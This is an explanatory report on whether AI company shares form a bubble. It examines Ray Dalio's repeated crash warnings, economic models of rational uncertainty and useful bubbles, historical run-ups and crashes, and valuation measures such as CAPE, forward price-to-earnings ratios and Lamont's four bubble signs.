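All of this fits the model, but two episodes are very few, and Pástor and Veronesi arrived at both dates by using the model to interpret the data. There was also a banking panic in 1857, which would have made share prices fall and fluctuate more whatever people believed about railways.

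### Does good news really lower prices?

The most serious challenge to the 2009 paper came in March 2026 from Gutierrez and Ready, who used Pástor and Veronesi's own code. The model has a simple version, in which the economy gets one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance, and a more realistic version, in which it can adopt at any time. Pástor and Veronesi had written that the two behave very similarly. Gutierrez and Ready found that, with the standard settings, share prices rise and then fall only in the simple version. In the more realistic version, prices keep rising until adoption.

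When the adoption date is fixed, people may think just before it that the technology is almost good enough. One more piece of good news can then change the forecast from "never" to "now", and the extra risk comes all at once. If the date can be chosen freely, the same news only brings adoption a little closer. The discount rate then rises gradually, and better profit prospects outweigh the increase throughout.

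Pástor and Veronesi seem to have missed this because, for the realistic version, they reported only the ratio of share prices to book value. That ratio rises and falls, but if book value per share doubles from $10 to $20 while the ratio drops from 5 to 3, the share price still goes up from $50 to $60. Gutierrez and Ready also tried 16 other combinations of settings, and none produced a fall in prices when the date was free. They got a fall only with settings they considered implausible.

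They then looked for the pattern that distinguishes the model, in which share prices fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, the profitability of the most expensive Nasdaq shares instead fell along with their prices. For AI, they studied the companies held by five large AI-themed funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together, even though about 70% of firms in one survey were already using AI. If the 2009 explanation were right, adoption at that level should have started to push prices down. This evidence is weaker than the work on the model, because nobody can measure how likely investors thought economy-wide adoption was, and the data ended ten months before Dalio's warning.

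In August 2026, five economists at the European Central Bank argued in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) that a correction was likely even if AI share prices were rational. They relied on the 2009 paper for the case in which prices are rational. As AI spreads, they argued, investors will demand a higher return for a risk they can't avoid, and prices will probably fall unless profits grow fast enough to compensate. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, profits normally do grow fast enough. The forecast in the Bloomberg column looks safer. The forecast was that AI companies' share prices would fall relative to their profits and book values as AI's importance became clearer, which can happen while shareholders are still making money.

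None of this affects the simpler argument from 2003 and 2006 that uncertainty about growth raises the value of a share and bad news about growth lowers it.

### How much uncertainty AI would need

The simpler argument also has a weakness, because it can justify almost any price. In the example with a discount rate of 8% and average growth of 4%, a price of $50 is justified if growth could be 2.8 percentage points above or below the average. A price of $100 is justified if it could be 3.5 points above or below. The second price is double the first, but nobody can measure investors' uncertainty about the distant future precisely enough to tell 2.8 from 3.5.

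The examples also assume that fast growth lasts forever. Suppose instead that the payout grows at 2% or 6% for 20 years and at 4% after that. The share is then worth $19.48 or $32.47, for an average of about $26. Uncertainty now adds only 4% to the price, compared with 33% before.

But 2% to 6% is a narrow range for a young AI company. If growth over those 20 years were equally likely to be −6% or 14%, the share would be worth about $54, more than twice its value with certain growth. So the theory could explain a very high price for a company that might either dominate its industry or shrink away. It is less convincing for a large company with a steady business, unless AI has made its future much harder to predict too.

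Pástor and Veronesi would presumably say that evidence can count against their theory because, as they argue in their Nasdaq paper, the uncertainty has to explain the size of the price swings as well as the price. A very high share price that barely moved would be hard to explain this way. But overconfident traders who keep changing their minds would also make prices high and unstable. Andersson and colleagues describe this behavioural explanation alongside the rational one, and both explanations predict a boom followed by a fall.

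The two explanations do imply different average returns. If investors are rational, people who buy shares in every promising technology should do reasonably well, because a few huge successes make up for the many failures. If investors are overconfident, these buyers should do badly even after counting the successes. Testing this requires records of many technologies, including forgotten ones, so the outcome of a single AI boom couldn't settle it.

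### AI shares as options

Some economists make a similar case by comparing shares to options. An option gives its owner the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. The owner can make a fortune if the thing becomes very valuable, and loses only what the option cost if it becomes worthless. Options are therefore worth more when the future is harder to predict. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) apply this to AI shares in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*. They think the prices of these shares include the chance that AI transforms whole sectors and creates new markets. Andersson and colleagues similarly explain the twentyfold rise in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia since 2022. They say investors saw a chance that Nvidia would become the next Google, and could lose no more than they put in.

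The comparison works best for companies with debts, but there the extra value comes partly from the lenders. Suppose a company owes $50, and its assets are equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. After repaying the loan, its shareholders will have $30 or $70, an average of $50. If the assets could instead be worth $20 or $180, their average value is still $100, but the shareholders now get nothing or $130, an average of $65. The lenders get $20 or $50, so on average they lose the $15 that the shareholders gain. Sensible lenders would charge more interest to make up for this. The effect of compounding growth is different because it makes the whole company more valuable.

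An option is also valuable because its owner can wait before spending much. In the 2009 model, people try the new technology for free and pay for it only once they know enough. Stroukal put AI investment in 2026 at more than $400 billion. A company that builds data centres before it knows how much customers will pay to use them has given up much of its freedom to wait.

### Borrowing

The 2009 model barely addresses Dalio's main worry. Its companies raise money only by issuing shares, and it represents all investors as a single typical investor, so there is nobody to borrow from and nobody who has to sell. The model could be right about the level of share prices and still fail to predict a crash that starts with debt.

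Rational uncertainty makes borrowing to buy shares more dangerous. If an investor borrows half the price of the $33.33 share and growth turns out to be 2%, the share is worth no more than the loan and the investor has nothing left. A careful lender would have forced a sale well before the price fell that far.

A price can therefore be reasonable and still fall in the way Dalio describes. Andersson and colleagues warn that withdrawals from investment funds could deepen a sharp fall in much the same way. Pástor's work is a good answer to anyone who treats high prices as proof of a bubble, but it gives no reason to expect any fall to be mild.

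### Caballero's useful bubble

Dalio and Pástor are mainly concerned with whether investors will earn enough to justify the prices they pay. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Ricardo Caballero (2026) asks what the rest of the economy might gain if they don't. In his model, investors overvalue AI for a while, and their mistake can leave the economy permanently richer.

The model economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital (data centres and other productive assets). AI investment shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Once the economy reaches the high level, those savings can keep it there. But if investors price everything correctly from the start, nobody has enough reason to build that much, and the economy stays at the low level. Temporary optimism raises the value of AI assets and makes it worthwhile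 to build more.

The outcome depends on how strong the optimism is and how long it lasts. If it fades before the stock of capital passes a threshold, the economy returns to where it began. If it fades later, prices fall but the data centres remain, and the economy can keep the higher level of capital without further optimism. Workers then earn higher wages, and inflation-adjusted interest rates end up lower than at the start.

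Interest rates rise during the build-up because investors put off spending to fund it. Dalio treats rising rates as the likely trigger for a crash, but in Caballero's model they are also a normal part of a boom that may end well. If higher rates ended the boom before it reached the threshold, investors would lose money and the economy would have no lasting gain.

The most important thing to know is therefore how close the real economy is to the threshold, but the model can't be used to estimate that. Caballero's good outcome is also harder to reach with AI than with railways, because companies replace AI chips after a few years. Unless they keep buying new ones after share prices fall, much of what the boom paid for will soon be out of date.

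## Past bubbles and Dalio's earlier warnings

When Dalio calls AI a classic bubble, he is mainly thinking of the American stock market of 1929 and the technology shares of 2000. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* that in June 2026 Dalio put the current market close to, but not at, the level of both years. He based this on his own indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation.

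### 1929 and 2000

| | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries in the boom | Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment, utilities | Software, computers, electronics |
| Central bank's interest rate before the peak | 3.5% to 6%, February 1928 to August 1929 | 4.75% to 5.75%, June 1999 to February 2000 |
| Loans to buy shares, relative to the market's value | About 9% | Under 2% |
| Peak | 3 September 1929 | 10 March 2000 |
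| Fall from the peak | 89% by July 1932 (Dow Jones index) | 77% by October 2002 (Nasdaq) |

Interest rates rose before both peaks, as Dalio's theory requires. In 1929 the last increase came less than four weeks before the peak. But the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has often raised rates without causing a crash. It raised its rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and February 1995, and American shares gained about a third in 1995.

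The rise in rates that worried Dalio in October 2026 also had a different cause, the supply of debt rather than central bank tightening. In November 2025 he had said that tight monetary policy typically pricks a bubble but that "we're not going to have that now" (Pringle, 2025, *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio*). In January 2026 he thought the Fed would probably keep policy easy and inflate the bubble further. A rise caused by the supply of debt could be harder to deal with than the tightening of 1929 or 2000, because a central bank can reverse its own rate increases but has less control over the yield that investors demand on a large supply of new bonds.

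The comparison with 1929 is weakest on borrowing to buy shares. In 1929, many buyers put up only a small part of the price, and brokers' loans reached about $8.5 billion in a market worth about $90 billion. Congress later gave the Fed the power to limit such loans, and since 1974 buyers have generally had to put up half the price. Investors owed their brokers a record $1.2 trillion in November 2025, but that was only about 2% of the market's value.

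That figure leaves out funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the market's daily moves. Dalio singled out these funds on the summer podcast, saying of the unsophisticated investors who buy them, "It's more like they're crapshooting" (Lichtenberg). Still, hidden borrowing would have to be very large for the total to match the 1929 level.

Low borrowing by shareholders isn't very reassuring, though, because it was just as low relative to the market in 2000, and the Nasdaq still lost more than three-quarters of its value. This is awkward for Dalio too, because it suggests that a technology crash can happen without lenders forcing many shareholders to sell.

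The financial crisis of 1873 may be a better comparison for corporate borrowing than either of Dalio's examples. The historian Liaquat Ahamed has compared AI with the railway mania that ended in that crisis. Jay Cooke & Company, the bank behind the Northern Pacific Railway, failed that September after it couldn't sell enough of the railway's bonds. Companies that borrow to build data centres also need lenders to keep buying their debt.

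All three booms depended on a fairly narrow group of companies. In 2000 this gave some protection to people who owned a broad mix of shares. The S&P 500 fell 49%, much less than the Nasdaq, partly because many companies outside technology had not become expensive. If AI companies now make up more of the S&P 500 than technology companies did then, people who hold the index would have less protection.

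Profits are another difference. Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, noted in August that profit margins had shrunk in earlier investment bubbles, whereas American companies' margins were now near record highs (Pringle). Goldman Sachs's chief global equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, saw no bubble in valuations that month but thought there might be an "earnings bubble" in technology. In that case the profits would be temporary, and shares could look reasonably priced just before profits fell. Peter Berezin of BCA Research compared this with the banks before 2008.

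### Industries whose prices doubled

We can't learn how often booms end badly from a list of famous crashes, because few people write histories of the booms that didn't. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tried to count both the booms that ended in crashes and those that didn't. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

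They looked for every American industry whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude simple recoveries, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them, the industry's shares then crashed, which they defined as a fall of at least 40% from a high at some point in the next two years.

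The odds of a crash went up steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Rise over the previous two years | Crashed within two years, United States | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years after the signal, and the others gained an average of 46%. Since the two groups were almost the same size, the overall average return was about zero, no worse than the whole market's. One industry that didn't crash was health care, whose shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

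Even in the 21 cases that did crash, the signal was a poor guide to timing. On average, prices rose another 30% after the signal and peaked about six months later. In nine cases the crash began within three months. But German technology shares kept rising for 23 months after the signal appeared in March 1998, and an investor who bet against them at the start could have gone bankrupt before being proved right. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

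Greenwood and colleagues also found that industries that crashed after a run-up tended to have more volatile prices, issue more shares, and show faster gains near the end and larger gains among newer companies. The finding on share issuance fits well with Dalio's concern about new shares. Strong sales growth did not help American industries avoid a crash. The researchers didn't examine borrowing, so we can't use their results to judge whether Dalio is right to put so much weight on debt.

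The 40 cases also overlap. Four of them belong to the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others to 1929, so the percentages are based on fewer than 40 independent episodes. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) repeated the analysis with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. In both datasets, prices on average went flat after a run-up.

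In the earlier study, Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes became more likely after a run-up but further booms did not. Goetzmann and colleagues looked at industries that had doubled in value in a single year and found that both became more likely, at least relative to the market. On their evidence, a boom is mainly a sign of large moves ahead, up or down.

There is even less evidence for the whole stock market. American shares have doubled in only 65 of the roughly 2,700 overlapping three-year periods since 1792. Within the next five years, the market doubled again after seven of those periods and lost the entire gain after ten. The evidence is weaker than even these small counts suggest, because a single boom can account for many overlapping periods.

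The 53% figure is also hard to apply to AI. AI companies are spread across chips, software, cloud computing and power, so the answer depends on which of them count as the industry. Their size also makes the test harder to pass. If AI companies make up 40% of the market and all other shares stay flat, a doubling of AI shares would raise the market by 40%, and they would beat it by only 60 percentage points. To beat it by 100, they would have to rise 167%. A small industry could pass by little more than doubling.

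### What a bubble leaves behind

Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026) share Caballero's view that a bubble can leave something useful behind. In *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*, they argue that governments should stop treating all bubbles as equally harmful. Jared Bernstein chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Aneil Kovvali and Jeffery Zhang teach law.

The abstract of their longer paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bernstein, Kovvali & Zhang on Constructive Bubbles* (2026), classifies bubbles by what drives them. Finance-driven bubbles come from borrowing, financial engineering and badly priced risk, and they leave little behind except a fragile financial system. Real-economy bubbles start with genuine excitement about a technology that could make the economy more productive. Investors still lose a lot when these burst, but infrastructure such as railways, power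 networks and telephone lines remains.

During the internet boom, telecoms companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that 85% of it was still unused in late 2005, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *Do We Need More Bubbles?*. Within four years of the bubble's end, the price of bandwidth had fallen by 90%, which was terrible for the people who had paid for the cables but greatly helped anyone who wanted to start an internet company.

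A sensible market might invest too little in innovation, because inventors keep only part of the benefit of what they invent, while competitors copy it and customers gain from it. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, puts the return to society at several times the return to the inventor, so innovation is chronically underfunded. A mania can make up some of the shortfall, at the expense of the investors who buy in last.

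Critics reply that this leaves out what governments do after a bubble bursts. The Fed cut short-term rates to a low of 1% after the internet bubble, which kept the recession mild but fed the housing boom that ended in the financial crisis of 2008. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* therefore describes the aftermath as extremely destructive. It is hard to know how much of the 2008 crisis to blame on a crash eight years earlier, since banks and regulators made many new mistakes in between.

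The two categories also overlap. Bernstein and his co-authors count electrification among the technologies that bubbles usefully funded, yet electrical and utility shares were at the centre of the 1929 crash, the most famous disaster caused by borrowing. AI could end up in both categories too, because heavy borrowing followed the initial excitement about the technology. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that innovation bubbles can bring real benefits if they are funded by shares rather than debt, and that policymakers should worry mainly if AI investment comes to depend on bank credit.

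Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" in a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman in November 2026, and also expected it to raise productivity significantly (Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*). Dalio has said much the same since at least June, when he added that "all great technology changes produce bubbles". "All" is probably too strong, since a review of 51 major innovations since 1825 found bubbles in about three-quarters of them, according to Valens Research's *Bubbles can spark innovation and foster growth* (2025).

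### Seven warnings in nineteen months

Dalio's October warning was at least his seventh about AI shares since March 2025. Apart from the price falls of spring 2025, anyone who sold because of the first six would have had little to celebrate by the time of the seventh:

| Date | What Dalio said | What the S&P 500 did next |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | "This looks very much like 1998, 1999" | Rose 17% by the next warning, from 5,599 |
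| 20 November 2025 | In bubble territory, with nothing pricking it yet | Rose 6% by the next warning, from 6,539 |
| 5 January 2026 | "In the early stages of a bubble" | Higher by October, from 6,902 |
| 3 June 2026 | Close to the levels of 1929 and 2000 | Higher by October |
| 30 July 2026 | "Classic signs" of a bubble | Higher by October |
| September 2026 | A bubble that will devastate many people | Higher by October |
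| 7 October 2026 | Close to the point where it begins to burst | At a record that week |

The index was higher in October than on any of the earlier dates because, as Prokerala reported, it set a record that week.

Dalio's March 2025 warning seemed right for about a month. He gave it at a CNBC conference in Singapore, after a fall that had wiped almost $4 trillion off the S&P 500 since February, according to The Edge Singapore. President Trump's tariffs then took the index down another 11% by 8 April. Dalio deserves some credit for saying at the same event that tariffs would cause "fighting" between countries. But the fall had little to do with AI, and shares soon recovered.

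He also said there that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, were "not going to make all that money". This prediction is more useful than most of his others because readers can eventually check it against the companies' accounts.

The comparison with 1998 and 1999 was less gloomy than it sounds, because stocks rose sharply before they crashed. The Nasdaq ended 1998 at about 2,190 and peaked at 5,049 well over a year later, so someone who sold at the end of 1998 missed a gain of 130%. But by October 2002 the index had fallen to 1,114, about half its level when that person sold.

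Dalio's descriptions of how close the bubble was to bursting don't fit together very well, though his warnings did become more urgent from June onwards. If March 2025 was like March 1998 or March 1999, the peak was due between March 2026 and March 2027. He later put the bubble at about 80% of the way to 1929 or 2000. Yet ten months after March 2025, he wrote that it was only in its early stages, in a post reported by Bove (2026) in *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’*.

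In November 2025 Dalio advised, "Don't sell just because there's a bubble". People who followed that advice made money over the next ten months. His judgment that nothing was yet pricking the bubble also held up well. Nobody can check his forecast of poor ten-year returns until 2035.

Dalio could also fairly object to using the S&P 500 alone. He has consistently recommended diversifying, and in 2025 that worked. The index gained 16% in dollars, but the dollar lost about 10% against other currencies, which would cut the gain to roughly 4% for a typical foreign investor. Bove reported that gold and emerging-market shares did much better. An investor who heard the March 2025 warning and moved some money out of American shares may have done very well without any crash in AI.

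### His older calls

Dalio's most painful mistake came in 1982. In his 2017 book *Principles*, he writes that he had correctly expected poorer countries to default on their debts to American banks. When Mexico defaulted that August, he told Congress and a television audience that a depression was coming. Instead, the Fed lowered interest rates, and American shares rose by more than half in the year after their August low. Dalio lost so much that he had to let all his employees go and borrow $4,000 from his father.

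Dalio's best-known successful prediction also concerned debt. Bridgewater saw in 2007 that the boom in housing and lending would end badly, and its main fund gained about 9.5% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 38%. Bridgewater had studied the banks' losses and invested accordingly, so its judgment was much more detailed than a public remark at a conference.

Dalio has also been too optimistic at times. On 21 January 2020, he told CNBC that "cash is trash". The S&P 500 began to fall a month later as the pandemic spread, and lost 34% in under five weeks. Few people could have foreseen that, and shares ended the year higher than when he spoke.

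Dalio's forecast from September 2022 is probably the closest to his present argument. He estimated that a rise in interest rates to about 4.5% would take roughly 20% off share prices. But when the Fed's target passed 4.5% in February 2023, the S&P 500 was about 5% above its level at the time of the forecast. The investor Jeremy Grantham, who had thought American shares were in a bubble before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, believes AI rescued them (Lichtenberg). In the valuation formula, the discount rate rose, but so did investors' hopes for growth.

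A few famous calls can't establish how good a forecaster Dalio is, because he has spoken in public for more than forty years and people mostly remember his most dramatic successes and failures. In these cases, he was often right about debts or interest rates but wrong about how shares would react, because a central bank or a new technology changed the outcome.

### Scoring a warning without a date

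A forecast needs a deadline because almost any market will crash if people wait long enough. Greenwood and colleagues found that an ordinary American industry had a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. If each period were independent, the chance of at least one crash in ten years would be:

1 − 0.86⁵ = 53%

Over twenty years it would be 78%. So an undated warning of a crash in a randomly chosen industry is about as likely to come true within ten years as a warning about an industry that has just doubled is within two. The second warning is informative because it has a deadline.

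Repeating the warning makes the problem worse. If a crash had begun at any time between March 2025 and October 2026, Dalio could have pointed to a warning he had given in the previous nine months. Greenwood and colleagues used their two-year limit partly so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim success when it burst in 2000. Robert Shiller, another Nobel laureate, pointed to high American share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

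Under the same rule, AI shares would have to fall at least 40% from a high within two years of each warning, by March 2027 for the one Dalio gave in March 2025 and by October 2028 for the one he gave in October 2026. This demanding test may be unfair to Dalio, who never promised a fall of that size. If AI shares lost 20% a year for four years, the warning would also count as a failure, although most investors would think it had been a very good one.

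The size of a fall also matters for judging how early a warning was. The S&P 500 would have to fall 19% from its level on 5 January 2026, and further from its October record, to return to its level of 12 March 2025. Most ordinary corrections are smaller. After a modest fall, Dalio could be right that the bubble was bursting, but people who had ignored his first warning would still be better off than those who sold.

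## Measures of whether AI shares are overpriced

Dalio based his comparison of the market with 1929 and 2000 on an indicator whose exact formula he keeps secret. The public measures that other investors and economists use disagree. In October 2026, American shares looked reasonably priced on one common ratio, but on another they were more expensive than at any time except around the peak of the internet bubble.

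### Dalio's bubble indicator

Dalio described his indicator in February 2021, in Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*. Bridgewater asked six questions about each company's shares and combined the answers into one reading for the whole market:

| Question | Percentile in February 2021 |
|---|---|
| How high are prices by traditional measures? | 82nd |
| How fast must profits grow for shares to beat bonds? | 77th |
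| How many new buyers have arrived? | 95th |
| How optimistic are investors? | 85th |
| How much are buyers borrowing? | Just under 80th |
| How heavily are businesses buying and building for the future? | Lowest of the six |
| All six combined | 77th |

A reading at the 77th percentile is higher than 77% of past readings. The combined indicator reached the 100th percentile in both 1929 and 2000.

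The answer to the second question depends partly on interest rates. If shares pay out 2% of their price each year and bonds yield 4%, the payouts have to grow by 2% a year for shares to match bonds. If bonds yield 5%, the payouts have to grow by 3%. Higher rates therefore raise the indicator even if share prices don't change. The sixth gauge was low in 2021 because companies had cut investment during the pandemic, and spending on data centres has presumably raised it a great deal since.

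The indicator had a partial test after February 2021, when Bridgewater counted about 5% of the 1,000 largest American companies as bubbles, mostly young technology companies. By the time of Dalio's later update, *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks*, those shares had fallen and the indicator was at the 40th percentile. But the S&P 500 kept rising until January 2022. Dalio had written that the indicator was fairly good at predicting which shares would do better over three to five years, but poor at timing.

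In a 2024 reading that Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, Dalio found the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) "a bit frothy" but not in a full bubble. In a CNBC interview in November 2025, he put the market at about 80% of the 1929 and 2000 levels, according to Fortune (2026). He said in June 2026 that it was close to those levels but gave no number, and the reports from Singapore don't include one either.

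It isn't clear what the 80% meant. If it was a percentile, the indicator had been higher in about a fifth of all months since 1900, or some 25 years in total, and had barely changed since February 2021. If Dalio meant 80% of the height of the old peaks, the reading could be much rarer. Dalio may also have changed the indicator, because Lichtenberg lists concentration among the things it measured in June, and concentration was not one of the six questions.

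### Price-to-earnings ratios

The forward price-to-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. According to FactSet data cited in the article *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated October 2026), the ratio for the S&P 500 was 19.0 on 16 October, slightly below its average over the previous five years (19.8) and almost equal to its average over the previous ten (19.1).

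The cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that one unusual year matters less. It stood at 41.07 on 1 October. *Valuing AI* (2026), by Grantham and the financial historian Edward Chancellor, gives an average of 17.6 since 1880 and peaks of 32.6 in 1929, 43.5 in 2000 and 38.6 in 2021.

Both ratios start from almost the same price, so dividing one by the other compares expected profits with past profits:

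41.07 / 19.0 = 2.16

Analysts thus expected next year's profits to be more than double the average of the past decade. Part of the gap arises because analysts usually ignore one-off costs that companies must include in their official accounts. Still, if profits had grown by a steady 3% a year after inflation, next year's would be only about 1.2 times that average.

The S&P 500 therefore cost about 19 times future profits if the forecasts were right, and about 41 times if profits fell back to their ten-year average. CAPE overstates how expensive shares are if the growth lasts, because it gives equal weight to years when today's largest companies earned far less. It is also a poor guide to when prices will fall, since it passed its 1929 peak in mid-1997 and kept rising for almost three more years.

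### When the profits are the bubble

A modest forward price-to-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the expected profits last. The strategist Gerard Minack, whom Grantham and Chancellor quote, points out that an investment boom raises profits before anyone knows whether the investment will pay off.

Suppose a chipmaker spends $40 making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $100. The chipmaker reports a $60 profit at once. The cloud company spreads the $100 over five years, so its profit falls by only $20 in the first year. Even if nobody pays to use the chips, the two companies together report $40 of extra profit that year. The cloud company then deducts the other $80 over the next four years, which leaves the two with a combined loss of $40, the cost of making the chips. An investor who valued both companies at 19 times their first-year profit would have added $760 to their value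 for a sale that ended in a loss.

New purchases can hide the later costs. In this example, combined profits stay positive as long as chip purchases grow by more than about 35% a year. The example exaggerates the problem because real cloud companies have paying customers, but it shows how profits could drop sharply when investment merely stops growing.

If profits came in a third below the forecasts behind the ratio of 19.0, the same share prices would be 28.5 times profits. If investors were then willing to pay only 15 times the lower profits, prices would fall by 47%. Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs and Berezin of BCA Research warned about this "earnings bubble".

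Investors may already doubt that the AI boom will last. Landoni and Wang put Nvidia's share price at about 18 times forecast profits on 19 October, a lower ratio than the whole market's. If Nvidia paid out all its profits and investors required a return of 9% a year, that price would imply profit growth of only about 3.4% a year after the next twelve months. Cisco, the main supplier of internet equipment in 2000, had a far higher ratio before its shares collapsed. Lichtenberg reported that in late July Alphabet's shares fell 4% and Meta's almost 10%, although both companies had announced strong earnings. Even at 18 times profits, Nvidia's shareholders could still lose a lot if its profits fell.

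### Market value and concentration

Fortune (2026) reported that David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, calculated on 10 August 2026 that all American corporate equity was worth over 400% of GDP. The figure was 204% at the peak in 2000 and 74% before the crash of 1987. Kelly included private companies, while the better-known "Buffett indicator" covers only listed ones. His ratio differs from Dalio's 400%, which compares shares with the money supply.

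This looks far worse than CAPE, but it mixes two things:

value / GDP = (value / profits) × (profits / GDP)

Price-to-earnings ratios were no higher in 2026 than in 2000, so the doubling of the stock market's value relative to GDP probably came mostly from profits growing faster than the economy. American companies earn some of those profits abroad, and American GDP doesn't count them. The ratio of market value to GDP is alarming mainly to someone who expects profits to fall back to their old share of the economy.

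The market is also very concentrated. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that 30 companies linked to AI made up 44% of the S&P 500's value, according to Grantham. If those companies lost 40% and all others stayed flat, the index would lose about 18%. This is a good reason to worry about the effects of a fall, but it is not evidence that prices are too high, since a company that earns a tenth of all profits should make up roughly a tenth of the market.

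AI can't explain all of the high prices. When Landoni and Wang first published their article in November 2025, the S&P 500 without the big technology companies looked even more extreme on some measures, and so did several foreign markets.

### GMO's rule

GMO, the investment firm Grantham co-founded, defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures how far prices typically stray from the trend. If prices followed a bell curve, they would be more than two standard deviations above the trend only about 2% of the time.

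GMO studied more than 300 such episodes. In large, developed stock markets, Grantham writes, prices had always fallen back to the old trend, as they did in America after 1929, 1972 and 2000. The few exceptions were in markets such as oil after 1970 and Indian shares, where the economics had changed. American shares met the definition again in 2021 but haven't returned to the trend since, which Grantham attributes to ChatGPT. In January 2026 he and Chancellor concluded that AI was a bubble, though Grantham saw none of the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares.

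GMO's method had one striking success in January 2000, when the firm forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade. It lost 3.5% a year. But the rule sets no deadline for a price to return to its trend. A price 60% above a trend that grows by 2% a year can stay flat for about 24 years and meet the trend without crashing. The rule also can't distinguish a bubble from a lasting improvement in profits until long afterwards.

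### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for four signs, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse". Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, found three of them at the start of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reported in November that Lamont now saw all four:

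| Sign | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation: prices are unreasonably high | Plausibly present | Stronger, but not "absurdly overvalued" |
| Bubble beliefs: many investors think prices are too high but will rise further | Present | Present |
| Issuance: companies sell unusually many shares | Absent | Present |
| Inflows: many new investors enter the market | Present | Present |

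His evidence that investors believed there was a bubble included an October 2025 survey in which 67% of individual investors called the market overvalued. The inflows came from American savers and from foreigners, who bought about 1% of all American shares in a year.

Lamont gives share issuance extra weight because he regards executives as the "smart money": they know their businesses well, and selling shares makes most sense when the price is too high. In January, companies were still buying back more shares than they sold. By his count in November, they had issued a net $2.4 trillion over twelve months, or 3.1% of the market's value.

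That figure depends almost entirely on one company. Lamont's method counts SpaceX's IPO at the company's full market value of $2.2 trillion, although SpaceX sold only a small part of the company. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market, compared with more than 5% at the 2000 peak.

Lamont's January and November figures also don't match. In January he estimated that companies were buying back about $500 billion a year more than they issued, but in November he put net buybacks for roughly the same period at $69 billion. He seems to have changed his method, so comparing January's −0.9% with November's 3.1% would be misleading. On the November figures, excluding SpaceX, the change over the year was about $260 billion, or a third of 1% of the market.

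The shift at the largest technology companies is more convincing. The Magnificent Seven bought back a net $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 but issued a net $276 billion in the latest year. They may simply have needed the money for data centres. When asked whether companies were selling because shares were overpriced or because they had to pay for AI, Lamont said it "could be both".

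Higher interest rates also made him more worried about prices. In January he had estimated that shares offered an expected return 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points above inflation-protected bonds, depending on the measure. At the height of the internet bubble, the gap was zero or negative. Long-term rates after inflation rose by about one point in 2026. By rough arithmetic, this cut the CAPE-based gap from 1.6 points to about 0.5. The gap based on forward profits changed much less, because the ratio of share prices to forward profits had fallen.

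In January Lamont had also described what a full AI bubble might look like. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would all go public, the Magnificent Seven would issue $1 trillion of shares, and CAPE would reach 80. By November only SpaceX had listed, and the Magnificent Seven's share issuance and CAPE were both far below those levels. Lamont based his 70% figure on judgment rather than a formula, and he told Lichtenberg that a successful Anthropic IPO and a wave of smaller ones would make him more confident.

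### Tests for accelerating prices

Some researchers ignore profits and look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. A price that rises 10% every year grows exponentially. If the yearly percentage gain keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential and can't continue for long. One theory is that this happens because buyers copy each other, so each rise attracts more of them.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe a standard formula for this pattern:

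log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

Here t is the date and T is when the acceleration has to end, perhaps in a crash. In a bubble, B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, which makes growth speed up as T approaches. Without the last term, a B of −0.5 and an m of 0.5 make the price rise by 14%, 17%, 23% and 65% in the four years before T. The last term adds swings that become more frequent as T approaches.

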